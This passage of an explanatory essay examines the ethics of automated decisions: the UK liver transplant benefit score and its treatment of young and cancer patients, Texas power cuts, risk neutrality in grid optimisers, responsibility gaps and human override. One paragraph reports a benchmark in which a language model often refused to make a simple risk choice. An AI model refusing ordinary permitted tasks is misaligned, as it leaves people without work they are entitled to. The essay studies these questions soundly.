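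The designers chose a five-year limit because they had no data for longer periods. In 2015, well before the scheme began, a patient group warned them in writing that the limit would undervalue transplants for young adults. Narayanan and colleagues couldn't find out why the warning had no effect.

The ranking can reasonably be defended because the choice is usually between a liver now and a liver later. If the 62-year-old would die within months while the 30-year-old could wait, treating the older patient first might save both. But this works only if the younger patient eventually gets a liver. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint response from seven patient organisations, includes the account of someone who waited over three years before a transplant at 39 and spent much of that time too ill to do anything but nap on a sofa. The score counts days alive, so it does not help a patient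 who is desperately ill but likely to survive. The organisations also cite modelling in which some older patients, not yet ill enough to qualify for the list, scored above many severely ill younger ones.

In 2023, the Financial Times reported the case of Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis who had learned of the score by accident. Her doctors knew little about it, and there was no way to appeal. The newspaper quoted a liver specialist as saying that nobody under 45 could score high enough to get priority, however ill. NHS Blood and Transplant replied that 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score in three years, and another 285 through other routes, so the specialist's claim was exaggerated. These figures don't show whether young patients got a fair share, which depends on how many were waiting and how ill they were. According to agediscrimination.info,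 younger patients already waited longer before the scheme existed, so the score didn't create the whole gap.

Extending the limit would raise a moral question as well as a data problem. Predictions over 20 years have to rely on people who had transplants 20 years ago, when treatment was different. And a score that counted every remaining year would put a 30-year-old far ahead of a 62-year-old, which many people would also call age discrimination. Someone has to decide how much a person's later years should count, and choosing a limit to suit the data settled that question without debate.

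### Patients with cancer

The problem for patients with cancer was harder to see. The model predicted that a patient with liver cancer would live longer without a transplant than an otherwise identical patient who didn't have cancer, which lowered the cancer patient's score. For most of the first three years, the score rarely allocated livers to patients with cancer.

The most likely explanation is the use of separate models for patients with and without cancer. People with liver cancer often join the list because of the tumour, while the rest of the liver still works fairly well. For example, NHS Blood and Transplant's reference patient with cancer had a bilirubin level of 22, and the one without had 62 (bilirubin is a waste product that builds up in the blood as the liver fails). A model fitted to the healthier group can easily predict long survival for a sicker patient unlike those it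 was based on. Each model could be reasonable for its own group, so an expert checking the weights one model at a time might miss the fault, which appears only when someone runs the same patient through both.

Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023) used the case to argue, in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, that patients and doctors need to be able to understand the basis for such decisions. A published formula isn't enough for that. The formula here consisted of ordinary regression equations, but its faults were exposed by running it on invented patients, which outsiders could do because a surgeon and his team had built a public calculator.

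### Whether the scheme saved lives

*Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (Allen, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) describes how the designers chose the score. Using records of past patients that hadn't gone into the models, they simulated who would have received each liver if the scheme had ranked people by need, by survival after transplant, or by the difference between the two. In the simulations, ranking by the difference led to the fewest deaths and the most years of life. Deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in the first two years after the launch, and survival after a transplant didn't get worse.

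This evidence supports the scheme, but it compares one period with another. In 2018 the UK also moved from sharing livers by region to sharing them nationally, and Narayanan and colleagues suspect that this, or a better measure of need, produced much of the improvement. Later figures are less impressive. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, from October 2025, reports that before the scheme 10–11% of patients died or became too ill for surgery within a year of joining the list. The yearly figure has since ranged from 6% to 12%. The pandemic disrupted some of those years, so the range doesn't show how well the score itself performs.

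Statisticians re-estimated the weights in October 2022, partly to correct the disadvantage for patients with cancer. In May 2023 they set the weight for being in hospital to zero in the models for patients without cancer. In April 2025 the patient organisations were still asking whether the cancer correction had worked. A formal review then proposed larger changes. According to PSC Support's *NLOS*, a September 2025 response to the draft report, these include a simpler score based on need, measures of quality of life, an appeals process, and an end to using age as an unadjusted factor. The review committee had finished by December 2025, when Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that Ian Rowe, who co-wrote the letter criticising implausible output, would help lead the work to implement the changes.

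### What the two cases have in common

Texas customers shared a hospital's protection from power cuts if they were on the same circuit. In the UK, the weight that the liver score gave to a young patient's future depended on the length of the follow-up period. Engineers and statisticians had ordinary technical reasons for both, and neither the utilities nor the health service intended to burden the groups that lost out. But lack of intent is a weaker excuse for the liver score, because patients had pointed out the problem three years before the score came into use.

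The Texas lists contained no information about race, yet minority residents seem to have gone without power for longer. Removing sensitive information from a rule therefore doesn't guarantee that it will affect groups equally. Narayanan and colleagues make a related point about the liver score. Public explanations listed its inputs, but the choice of outcome to predict, five-year survival, mattered more.

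The liver formula was much easier to investigate than the Texas power cuts, because anyone with the calculator could change a patient's age and see how the score changed. In Texas, researchers had to infer outages from satellite images because utilities in Houston and San Antonio refused to release neighbourhood figures. But a flaw in a national formula affects every patient in the same way, whereas local decisions can vary. The head of the Dallas utility said he had ordered his staff to spread the outages evenly across the city. Some patients disadvantaged by the liver score got transplants because doctors could still choose who received the livers allocated outside the national scheme.

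Software can be slow to correct, even though it might seem easier to change than a network of wires. PSC Support complains that the health service left agreed changes to the liver scheme undone for more than five years, and calls for better IT systems. In September 2019, an update to the kidney and pancreas schemes accidentally introduced an untested change to the liver scheme. The change altered the number of patients the scheme listed for offers and took eight days to remove.

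People working from lists made the Texas power cuts, so the case isn't evidence against automated optimisers, though it does show that burdens can be unequal without one. The liver scheme is more informative about formulas, but it replaced regional rules that already left younger patients waiting longer, and no country has run the same national list with doctors choosing every recipient. Both cases are well known because something went wrong, so they can't show how often such systems fail.

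A better program would not have been enough in Texas either. An optimiser with the same circuits and the same constraint protecting hospitals would have kept the same neighbours of those hospitals connected. It could have spread the remaining cuts more evenly, but only if someone had included that aim in its objective and the shortage had left enough circuits to rotate.

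## Risk, and on whose behalf the system takes it

In February 2021, ERCOT's operators cut power to customers, which was certain to cause harm, to avoid a possible collapse of the grid, which would have caused more. An optimiser can make that kind of choice only if someone has specified how it should compare a certain loss with a chance of a bigger one. The usual method is to compare the average loss from each option, as in the four-feeder town calculations that used expected deaths.

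### Expected utility and risk neutrality

To find an option's expected utility, a program multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. If utility counts lives saved, a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody comes to

0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5

A system that maximises expected utility chooses this gamble over saving one person for certain. It is risk-neutral, meaning that it ranks options only by their average outcome, however widely the outcomes vary. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) illustrates this with coin tosses. One wins 10 or loses 1, and another wins 1,000,010 or loses 1,000,001. Both have an expected value of 4.5, so a risk-neutral system ranks them equally.

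Such a system can still be cautious about money. Suppose the utility of a sum is its square root, so that each extra pound adds less than the one before. A certain £100 has a utility of 10, and a 50% chance of £300 has an expected utility of 8.66. The system takes the £100, although the gamble is worth £150 on average. But it remains risk-neutral about utility itself. If its utility is the number of lives saved, with each life counting equally, it will not accept a lower expected number of lives saved in exchange for more certainty.

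Many people would play safe anyway. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite experiments with money in which 56–81% of participants were risk-averse and only 13–29% were risk-neutral. A preference for safety that remains even when every unit is worth the same is "pure" risk aversion, in the terms of the philosopher Johanna Thoma. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, argues that the standard way of designing AI systems rules it out, usually without anyone noticing. Designers write down how well each outcome meets the system's goals, then have the system maximise the average. (If utility merely summarised someone's preferences, it could include their caution too.)

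### The moral proxy problem

Thoma assumes that today's machines aren't morally responsible for what they do, and so act as proxies for people. The moral proxy problem is that it is often unclear which people they represent. A machine may stand in for the person who would otherwise have faced a single choice, such as a driver or dispatcher, or for the designer or regulator who settles thousands of such choices at once.

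Thoma's main example is an automated rescue centre with one team and two fatal accidents. The team is certain to save one person if it goes to Accident 1. If it goes to Accident 2, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody. A human dispatcher might face this choice once in a career. Thoma thinks many would pick Accident 1 after careful thought, and that doing so is neither irrational nor immoral. Accident 2 offers a higher average of 1.5 lives saved, but a dispatcher who chooses once will never see that average, and picking Accident 2 carries a 50% risk that everyone dies when one person could have been saved.

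The software's designer faces a different choice, because the same rule will apply in every rescue centre that uses it. Over 100 independent cases, always going to Accident 1 saves exactly 100 people, while always going to Accident 2 saves 150 on average. The second policy does worse than the safe one only if 33 or fewer attempts succeed, which has a probability of about 0.04%. A designer who still chose the safe policy would give up about 50 lives on average to avoid a very small risk. Thoma concludes that software acting for designers or regulators should be risk-neutral, while software acting for individual dispatchers should sometimes play safe.

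The long-run argument is weaker when the averages are close. Thoma also considers a version in which the chance of saving the three is only 34%, so that the gamble saves 1.02 people on average. A risk-neutral system still takes it. But over 100 cases, gambling does worse than the safe option about 46% of the time, and it would take more than 30,000 cases to bring that below 0.5%. A designer could tell the software to gamble only when the average was at least a quarter higher. The software would then accept the 50% gamble and refuse the 34% one, and refusing it would save only two fewer lives on average per 100 cases.

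Thoma doesn't think that either answer is free of costs. People reasonably disagree about risk, which is a reason for companies and governments not to impose one attitude on everyone. Some philosophers want owners of driverless cars to choose their car's ethical settings, and Thoma suggests that these should include a setting for risk. On the other hand, designers really do determine the total, and they would have to ignore that to build in a dispatcher's caution. Nor can the two sides simply share the decision, in Thoma's view, because they would first have to agree whether they were deciding one case or thousands. (This also makes it harder to share responsibility between designers and users.)

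Personal settings wouldn't work on a power grid, where one switch decides for everyone on a feeder. The people at risk also differ from both of Thoma's candidates. Four people are in danger at the two accidents. If they didn't know which accident they were in, each would have a 25% chance of living under the safe option and a 37.5% chance under the gamble. Each of them can only live or die, so a dispatcher who chooses the safe option isn't protecting any of them from a range of outcomes. The person at Accident 1 could object that they know where they are, as residents of Flats could. But the reasoning supports the gamble even if the choice is made only once.

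### The moral prior problem

Thoma's figure of 100 cases, like the 50% chance of success, is an assumption that someone has to supply. The "moral prior problem" is the objection that such assumptions determine what an automated system will do before it processes any case, and that the procedure alone therefore isn't enough to produce an ethical choice. A prior here is a belief or choice that people supply from outside the program.

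Simulations of the rescue centre illustrate the objection. They varied the number of cases, the number of people at Accident 2 and the chance of saving them, with 10,000 runs for each combination. The program favoured Accident 2 if always going there did worse than always going to Accident 1 in fewer than 0.5% of the runs. All of these numbers affected the result, including the 0.5% limit. In one example, Accident 2 involves a train with 1,000 passengers, and the chance of saving them all is 1%. Over 550 cases, always going to the train does worse only if every attempt fails, and the chance of that is 0.99⁵⁵⁰, or 0.4%. This is below the limit, so the program would always abandon the person it could certainly save for a rescue that is 99% certain to fail. That sounds absurd, but less so given that each attempt saves ten people on average.

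The simulations also varied how the program represented uncertainty about the chance of success. In one version, the program drew a new chance between 0 and 100% for every case. With three people at Accident 2, the results matched those for a fixed 50% chance, so the gambling policy did worse about 0.04% of the time. In another version, the program drew one chance and used it for the whole series, and over 100 cases the gambling policy did worse about 34% of the time.

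The two versions describe different situations. In one, some rescues are harder than others and the differences even out. In the other, nobody knows how good the team is at this kind of rescue, and if it is bad at one, it is bad at all of them. An engineer can't choose between these as a matter of coding style, because one of them describes the facts better. This answers the objection that a technical choice with no moral content changes the ethical output.

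A different example supports the objection better. Suppose a programmer wants a random range for the chance of success. The chance averages 62.5% if the program draws the lower limit first and then an upper limit above it, but 37.5% if it draws the upper limit first and then a lower limit below it. With two people at Accident 2, the expected number of lives saved is 1.25 under the first method and 0.75 under the second, so the order of two lines of code determines where the team goes. Few people reviewing the software would think to check that order, although a comparison with records of past rescues should reveal the error.

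This objection doesn't show that automated systems can't make ethical choices. Expected utility favours Accident 2 whenever the chance of success multiplied by the number of people exceeds one, so it doesn't need the number of cases or the 0.5% limit. Those parts of the simulations test Thoma's long-run argument rather than expected utility, the rule that most systems follow. More importantly, a human dispatcher also starts with beliefs about the odds and an attitude to risk that came from somewhere else. If outside influences ruled out ethical choice, people couldn't make ethical choices either. The objection does show that running the procedure can't justify its inputs, whether these are odds of rescue or the $3,000 assigned to a lost megawatt-hour on Flats.

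### A gamble with the whole grid

Suppose a grid operator is short of supply and has two options. It can cut 1,000 MW for certain, or it can cut nobody and accept a 2% chance that the grid collapses, losing all 40,000 MW of its load. (These figures are invented. The loss would be twice the peak of ERCOT's orders in 2021.) The expected loss from waiting is

0.02 × 40,000 = 800 MW

A program that minimises expected megawatts lost therefore gambles. The long-run argument gives it much less support than it gives the rescue centre:

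| | Rescue centre | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| Safe option | Save 1 person | Cut 1,000 MW |
| Average result of the gamble | 1.5 people saved | 800 MW lost |
| Chance that the gamble does worse in one case | 50% | 2% |
| Chance that it does worse over 100 cases | 0.04% | 32% |

Over 100 shortages, always cutting loses 100,000 MW in total, while always gambling loses 80,000 MW on average. But gambling has a 32% chance of causing three or more collapses, and three would lose 120,000 MW. Because the losses from gambling depend on a few rare collapses, they average out very slowly. The chance that gambling loses more than cutting would fall below 0.5% only after more than 5,000 shortages, which would take over 500 years on a grid with ten such shortages a year.

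Making the choice for many districts at once would give a large grid its repetitions faster only if the districts' risks were independent. Suppose the grid consists of 40 districts of 1,000 MW, each with an independent 2% chance of failing. The expected loss is 800 MW, and the chance of losing more than 5,000 MW is only about 0.01%, because at least six districts would have to fail at the same time by chance. If there is instead a 2% chance of a collapse in which all 40 fail together, the expected loss is the same, but the chance of losing more than 5,000 MW is 2%. As with the rescue team with one unknown success rate, the cases aren't independent, so the average gives little reassurance.

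If a company sold the same software to 500 grids, the software could handle 5,000 shortages in a year, and gambling might look sensible again to the company. But each resident depends on only one grid, so the moral proxy problem returns at a larger scale. The shortages might not be independent either, since one cold front can strain several grids and one software error could affect them all.

The gamble may still be justified. If the operator randomly chose which 1,000 MW to cut, each resident would have a 2.5% chance of losing power under the certain cut and a 2% chance under the gamble. Residents could reasonably prefer the gamble if losing power were equally bad either way.

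Counting only the megawatts lost understates the harm of a collapse, which can last for days. A four-hour planned cut would withhold 4,000 MWh. The gamble's expected loss is greater than that if a collapse would last longer than five hours, and it reaches 57,600 MWh for a three-day collapse. A risk-neutral program that counted energy instead of megawatts would therefore make the cut. Even energy probably understates the harm, since people in a collapse can't go to a warm house across town, and the hospital may be running out of fuel. Much of the apparent need for risk aversion on a grid comes from measuring the losses badly.

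The probability is harder to correct. Gambling has the lower expected loss in megawatts only if the chance of collapse is below 2.5%, and no operator has enough collapses on record to tell 2% from 3%. Two collapses in 100 shortages would have a 27% probability if the true chance were 2%, and 23% if it were 3%. Some caution can therefore improve even the average result. Greenough, Murakami and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal SVI-Weighted PSPS Decisions with Decision-Dependent Outage Uncertainty*, studied a program that switches off power lines to prevent wildfires. In cases the program hadn't planned for, on a 24-node test network, allowing for errors in the estimated probabilities reduced average monthly costs by 1% compared with a risk-neutral approach.

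### Who chooses how cautious to be

An engineer can make a grid program more cautious by giving large losses extra weight or by limiting the danger directly, but someone has to choose the weight or the limit. If every megawatt lost beyond 10,000 counted double, the collapse would count as 70,000 MW. The gamble would then score 1,400 against 1,000 for the certain cut, and the program would select the cut. *Quantifying Metrics for Wildfire Ignition Risk from Geographic Data* (2024) uses a limit, minimising the power cut while keeping wildfire risk below a set level. A grid operator could similarly forbid any plan with more than a 0.1% chance of collapse.

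That choice is in dispute before California's utility regulator. The state's three large electricity companies want to give catastrophic losses extra weight when they calculate whether burying a power line is worth the cost, and they argue that the regulator's existing framework allows this as long as they also report risk-neutral figures. Mussey Grade Road Alliance (2026), a residents' group, replies that any extra caution should reflect the attitudes of the customers who pay for it. The companies may keep about 10% of their capital investments as profit, so they gain when expensive projects look worthwhile. The consumer group TURN (2025) warned that extra weighting can make a project appear to pay for itself when its costs exceed its expected benefits.

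Both groups are parties to the argument, but their point about incentives is good, and it complicates Thoma's account. On Thoma's reasoning, the companies should be risk-neutral because they set policy for thousands of lines, yet they are asking for permission to be cautious. The long-run argument applies to someone who cares only about the total harm. A company must also consider its profits and liabilities, so a regulator can't assume that the company's attitude to risk is the one the public would choose.

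A language-model agent may have an attitude to risk that nobody at the utility chose. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, offered models a choice between a sure number of tokens and a 50% chance of 20. Newer models were generally closer to risk neutrality than older ones, perhaps because they more often calculate the average payoff. Claude Opus 5 was an exception, and Opus 5.5 often refused to choose. GPT-5.6 Sol chose the same way whether the tokens were for itself, a person or another AI. Five of the nine models distinguished between recipients, and all five were at least as cautious for a person as for themselves or another AI. Developers can also train a model to have a chosen degree of caution, as Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) did with some success in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*.

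A utility couldn't learn an agent's attitude to risk from a few low-stakes trials. In the tests by Mikaelson and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral when about $10 was at stake, but at $10 million it would give up roughly 8% of the average payoff for certainty. Wording also mattered, because some models seemed to treat a level as one they must never risk crossing when the scenario said that falling below it would trigger a definite consequence, such as a bridge closing. An agent might therefore gamble if an operator described the shortage in expected megawatts, but order the cut if the operator mentioned the frequency at which power stations disconnect. All these experiments used even odds, so they don't show how any model would treat a 2% chance of losing the whole grid.

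## Who is responsible, and which decisions people should keep

Suppose the town's utility bought its optimiser from a software company. The regulator approved a formula that minimises money lost plus $10 million for each expected death. One January evening, the program proposes cutting power to Flats for four hours, because this scores $360,000 and the next best plan, cutting Hill, scores $440,000. The operator on duty accepts, and a resident of the new care home dies when her oxygen machine stops. The care home had doubled the expected deaths on Flats to 0.012 per hour without power, but nobody had updated the program's figure. With the right figure, Flats would have scored $600,000 and the program would have proposed cutting Hill.

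The woman's family want to know who is responsible. The optimiser isn't a moral agent, so any responsibility must lie with a person or an organisation. Some philosophers argue that certain machines can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. They call this a responsibility gap.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from how we usually assign responsibility for machines. We hold the operator responsible for the results if the machine works as its manual describes, and the manufacturer if it doesn't. For example, a candle maker is at fault if a candle explodes, but not if someone burns down their house with an ordinary one. Matthias thinks this is fair because whoever controls a machine should be responsible for it, and the manual transfers control from the maker to the user.

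Machines that learn while they work don't fit this pattern. In one of Matthias's examples, the lifts in an office tower learn the building's traffic by trial and error. One leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses a meeting, which proves expensive. The manufacturer can say that the lift had changed its own settings since delivery. The manufacturer also couldn't have removed every error beforehand, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some.

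Sparrow (2007) applies similar reasoning to weapons in *Killer Robots*. In his example, an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers may have warned the army that it could attack the wrong targets, and they can't control what it learns later. An officer who orders artillery fire is responsible for shells that land off target, but Sparrow thinks it becomes unfair to hold the aircraft's commander responsible once the aircraft really chooses its own targets. Punishing the aircraft would make no sense unless it could suffer. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but are too young to be responsible themselves.

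Together, the two papers give roughly this argument:

1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if that person had enough control over it.
2. Some machines change their behaviour as they learn, so their makers can't control what they do in a particular case.
3. The people who use these machines often can't control them either, because the machines act too fast or have more information.
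4. The machines can't be responsible themselves.
5. So some machines cause harm for which it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible.

Matthias thinks such machines are too useful to give up, so morality and law will have to deal with the gap in responsibility. Sparrow concludes that armies shouldn't use them. He argues that respect for an enemy requires that somebody can answer for each death, and that grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and what their reasons were.

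The second premise isn't true of the town's optimiser, because its formula doesn't change after the utility installs it. Matthias makes a similar exception for programs that store their knowledge as explicit rules, because people can inspect and correct those rules. The learned load-shedding model is more like the lifts, because nobody can predict what it will do by inspecting it, although, like the optimiser, it doesn't change after installation.

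The third premise is true of any device that acts within a fraction of a second, including an under-frequency relay. But nobody thinks relays create a responsibility gap, because engineers chose the threshold. People's lack of control during an emergency doesn't matter much if they had enough beforehand.

### Replies that nobody need worry about a gap

Himmelreich (2019) rejects the assumption that commanders have no control over whether autonomous weapons do harm, and argues that superiors can be responsible because they are in command. A power company's managers are in a similar position. They can't predict in the morning which street will lose power that evening, but they decided to let the program control the switches and they can disconnect it.

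Matthias concedes in a footnote that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. This is important because if people can be responsible for putting a risky machine to work, their responsibility may not require control over each thing it does.

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, defines a responsibility gap as a case where nobody is responsible for what a system does and the system's autonomy is the reason. But autonomy doesn't excuse carelessness or malice. If an engineer sends out a self-driving vehicle without trying to reduce the risks and it injures bystanders, she is to blame, even though she couldn't have predicted that accident. A gap can therefore arise only when everyone took proper care, and Königs challenges those who believe in gaps to describe such a case.

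Suppose everyone is careful, the figures are right, and a grid's control program minimises deaths by cutting power to Offices in each shortage. Each four-hour cut causes 0.004 expected deaths, so 250 shortages would cause one death on average. Nobody is to blame for that death, but the same would be true if a person with the same figures opened the switch, so the program's autonomy isn't the reason.

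The learned model is a better candidate for a responsibility gap. Suppose an unfamiliar failure leads it to cut three times as much load as it should. The engineers tested it thoroughly and couldn't have foreseen this failure, but they knew that neural networks can go badly wrong in unfamiliar situations. If a simple cap on the size of the cut would have prevented the harm, leaving it out was careless. There is a responsibility gap only if no reasonable precaution would have helped, so such gaps seem possible on a grid but probably rare.

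Königs also doubts that such gaps would do much harm. A gap never protects a careless company, which answers the worry that companies will become careless if nobody can blame them. Königs separates being to blame from having a moral duty to pay for the damage, and questions whether it is always unjust to make blameless people pay. Königs also thinks people can express respect in other ways, such as putting up monuments, and that the best way to respect civilians is to avoid killing them.

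This is convincing in principle, but a family may find it very hard to show that a company was careless with software that only the company understands, so the company's incentive to be careful could weaken anyway. Sparrow's point about relatives also partly holds. Even when nobody did anything wrong, the utility can still explain why this feeder lost power, and it owes the family that explanation.

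Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that there is a gap. On this view, people are responsible for harm we can trace to them, and if we can't trace it to anyone and the machine isn't a suitable target for blame, it is a mistake to demand a culprit. That seems right about a death from lightning, but the family can reasonably expect more from the utility, because people chose to install the program and benefit from it. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, suggest that one of the main questions still in dispute is the old one of how much weight theories of responsibility should give to reactions such as resentment and gratitude.

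In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose filling the gap with "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of high enough standing voluntarily accepts responsibility in advance for whatever a machine does. A utility's chief executive could do this for its load-shedding program. This would partly answer Sparrow's worry about unfairness, because the executive would have agreed to it. Residents would also know whom to question. But the promise would mean little if the executive lost nothing when the program went wrong.

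Part of the disagreement comes from the word "responsible", which has several meanings. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes being to blame for harm, having to explain it to the people affected, having to answer for it in public, and having a duty to prevent it. Even if nobody is to blame for a death, a utility company may still have people whose job is to explain it, compensate the family and stop it from happening again.

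### Whether a gap might be welcome

Most of these writers assume that a responsibility gap would be bad if it existed. Danaher (2022) argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that a gap is sometimes welcome. In a tragic choice, moral duties conflict and none clearly outweighs the others, so any choice leaves a duty unmet. For example, a doctor may have two dying patients but only enough time and resources to save one.

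Danaher describes three ways to cope with a tragic choice. People can persuade themselves that there was no real conflict, pass the choice to somebody else, or make it and live with it. Passing it to other people may only move the distress, as when Facebook's content moderators look at traumatic material so that its users don't have to. Delegating it to a machine causes less distress because the machine feels none, but only if we don't then trace the responsibility back to a person. Danaher limits the argument to tragic choices and reliable systems, and warns that people who delegate too much may lose the ability to make moral decisions.

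The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci objects that people who delegate a choice keep all their responsibility for it. If a hospital's managers would be responsible for dividing a budget themselves, it is hard to see why they should be less responsible when they let a machine divide it. Danaher replies that it can be blameless to hand a dispute to an arbitrator, whatever the arbitrator decides, because the point of an arbitrator is to separate the decision to hand over the dispute from the decision that settles it.

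An arbitrator, though, weighs the claims independently, while the optimiser uses weights that the utility and the regulator gave it. Most of the tragedy in choosing between Hill and Flats lies in deciding how many dollars an expected death should count for, and people still have to make that decision. The program can spare the operator from picking a district by hand at six in the evening, which is a real benefit because an operator who did that and then heard of a death might never get over it.

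One objection to Danaher's view is that software makes tragic choices harder to ignore, because programmers have to state the trade-offs exactly. Danaher accepts that this can happen, but replies that designers could sometimes make a system deliberately opaque. Deliberate opacity would be a mistake for a public utility, because residents could no longer see the $10 million figure and argue about it. It would also help organisations avoid blame. Danaher discusses the charge that Facebook tried to avoid blame in this way when it cited the complexity of its advertising system, which had facilitated antisemitic adverts.

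Danaher proposes a social insurance fund that would pay the victims of unexpected harm without making any individual liable. People could support such a fund even if they reject the rest of the argument, because it would help families whether or not anyone was to blame.

### Many hands and the moral crumple zone

The death in the care home raises a different difficulty, because several people could have prevented it. The utility could have updated its figures, and the operator could have refused the plan. Even with the old figures, the program would have cut Hill if the regulator had set the value of an expected death at $16 million instead of $10 million. Philosophers call it the problem of many hands when so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to say who is responsible. Königs distinguishes this problem from the responsibility gap because it also arises without autonomous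 machines. The Texas lists that left out gas wells and compressors are an example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* adds that more complex systems make responsibility harder to assign.

Suppose the software company, the utility, the regulator and the operator each have an independent 50% chance of noticing an outdated figure if they check. If all four check, the error gets through 6.25% of the time. If one of them skips the check, this rises to 12.5%, which may seem a small difference to whoever skipped it. If each relies on the others to check, the error always gets through. The fact that the others could have caught it doesn't excuse any of them.

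Kiener (2025) therefore thinks it is better to speak of an abundance of responsibility than of a gap, since many people are responsible when AI causes harm. This describes the care home case well. But a family can still have nobody to deal with if each organisation refers them to the next.

Blame can also fall on the wrong person. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. According to Danaher, Elish argues that self-driving systems can unfairly shift blame from the companies that own and control the technology to its human users, who usually had no say in its design. An organisation that fears a gap, where nobody is to blame, may even create a crumple zone by putting a person next to the machine mainly to have somebody to hold responsible.

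### The software company, the utility, the regulator and the operator

To sort out the care home case, it helps to ask what each party controlled and what would count as carelessness:

| Party | What it controlled | What would make it blameworthy |
|---|---|---|
| Software company | The search method, the manual and the warnings | Hiding a known fault, or not saying that the figures need regular updates |
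| Utility | The figures, the connection to the switches and the operator's instructions | Having no way to find out that a care home had opened |
| Regulator | Approval of the formula | Approving it without asking which districts would lose power most often |
| Operator | Accepting or refusing one plan | Accepting it after hearing about the care home |

On the facts given, the utility is the most clearly to blame. It was responsible for the figures, and because care home openings are public, one phone call a year to the local council might have been enough to keep them up to date. If the software company had promised to update the data, it would bear most of the blame, but the utility would still be at fault if it never checked that the company was doing so.

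The regulator's responsibility is harder to judge. A higher value for an expected death would have kept the power on in Flats that evening, but this doesn't show that $10 million was a careless choice. People can reasonably disagree about the number, and any number will turn out badly for somebody. The regulator would be at fault if it had approved the formula without testing it. A test on the four feeders would have shown that the formula cut off Flats every time, and the regulator could then have asked whether residents there had agreed to that.

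An operator's approval is poor evidence of blame if the operator lacked the information, the time or the authority to refuse. Suppose an inquiry found the operator's name on the approval, but the screen had shown "Flats, four hours, $360,000" and an "Accept" button, and the operator had had ten minutes and no list of care homes. Blaming the operator would then be a clear case of a moral crumple zone. It would be different if the care home's manager had phoned to say that a resident depended on an oxygen machine, because the operator would then have had all three.

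Ordinary carelessness explains the woman's death, so it left no responsibility gap. Outsiders could still think there was one if the utility reported only that the program had selected the feeder.

### Weizenbaum's prohibition and Moor's three maxims

Even if we can always find someone to hold responsible, there may be decisions that people shouldn't hand over. In a passage that Moor quotes, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum accepts that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, and may sometimes get them right, but says people ought not to give them such tasks. He argues that computers are alien to human concerns, so they would always reach their decisions on grounds that no human being should accept.

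Moor answers that Weizenbaum confuses a lack of information with a lack of competence. A doctor from another culture may treat patients better than anyone who grew up with them, and a computer that can't get an infection may still be good at choosing drugs to treat one. We find out whether a computer's grounds for a decision are acceptable by examining the reasons it gives and the results it gets. Moor claims only that Weizenbaum hasn't shown that computers can't judge as well as people, not that they ever will.

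Moor then considers three rules that sound sensible and rejects each of them:

- Computers should never make decisions that people want to make. A computer that told people which shoe to put on first would be an intolerable nuisance, but if one made far better medical decisions than doctors, the lives saved would matter more than the doctors' wish to decide.
- Computers should never make decisions that people can make more competently. Some work is so dangerous or dull that it would be better to accept slightly worse decisions and spare people from doing it.
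- Computers should never make decisions that people can't override. If computers drove more safely than people, and accidents soared whenever passengers took over, it would be better not to let them.

The third rule matters most on a grid. Moor's example shows that the ability to override isn't always valuable, and the under-frequency relay supports this, since a relay that had to wait for permission would be useless. But in his example, we already know that overriding makes things worse. A utility with a new program doesn't know this, so it has good reason to keep the ability to override until it does.

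In *Why should we ever automate moral decision making?*, Conitzer (2024) gives seven reasons for letting machines make such decisions. Machines can be faster, handle more cases, search among more options, predict consequences better, follow a more transparent process and cost less, and people sometimes judge badly, for example when they are tired or have a personal stake. Conitzer doesn't argue that these advantages outweigh the risks. Speed is among the most dangerous reasons to automate, because nobody can review a decision before it takes effect, so the harm has no obvious limit. Automating to handle many small decisions is safer, because people can check a sample.

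A person can also contribute less when software narrows the options first. In kidney exchanges, which match donors to patients, software chooses among a vast number of possible combinations. A committee could pick from a shortlist, but the software would have to make moral judgements to draw it up. Similarly, a grid operator who sees three plans out of many millions is choosing among options that already score well under the formula. The utility could make the operator's choice more meaningful by having the program produce plans that do best under different objectives, such as the fewest deaths and the least money lost.

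Letting people override the machine also has a drawback that Moor's car example leaves out. A fixed process is appealing partly because nobody can bribe it, and that advantage shrinks if a person can change the result. Conitzer suggests allowing people to overrule the machine only if a large majority of human judges agree. This could work for kidneys, where the judges have time to meet, but not for most power shortages.

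### What people say they want

Moor's first rule raises the question of which decisions people want to keep. Dinerstein's *Moral Judgments Are Better Left To Humans Not Machines* describes a 2018 study by the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray. They recruited people online, about 240 for each survey, and asked whether a human or a machine should make moral decisions. The scenarios included driving, parole, an operation to cure paralysis with a 5% risk of death, and a drone strike that could injure or kill civilians.

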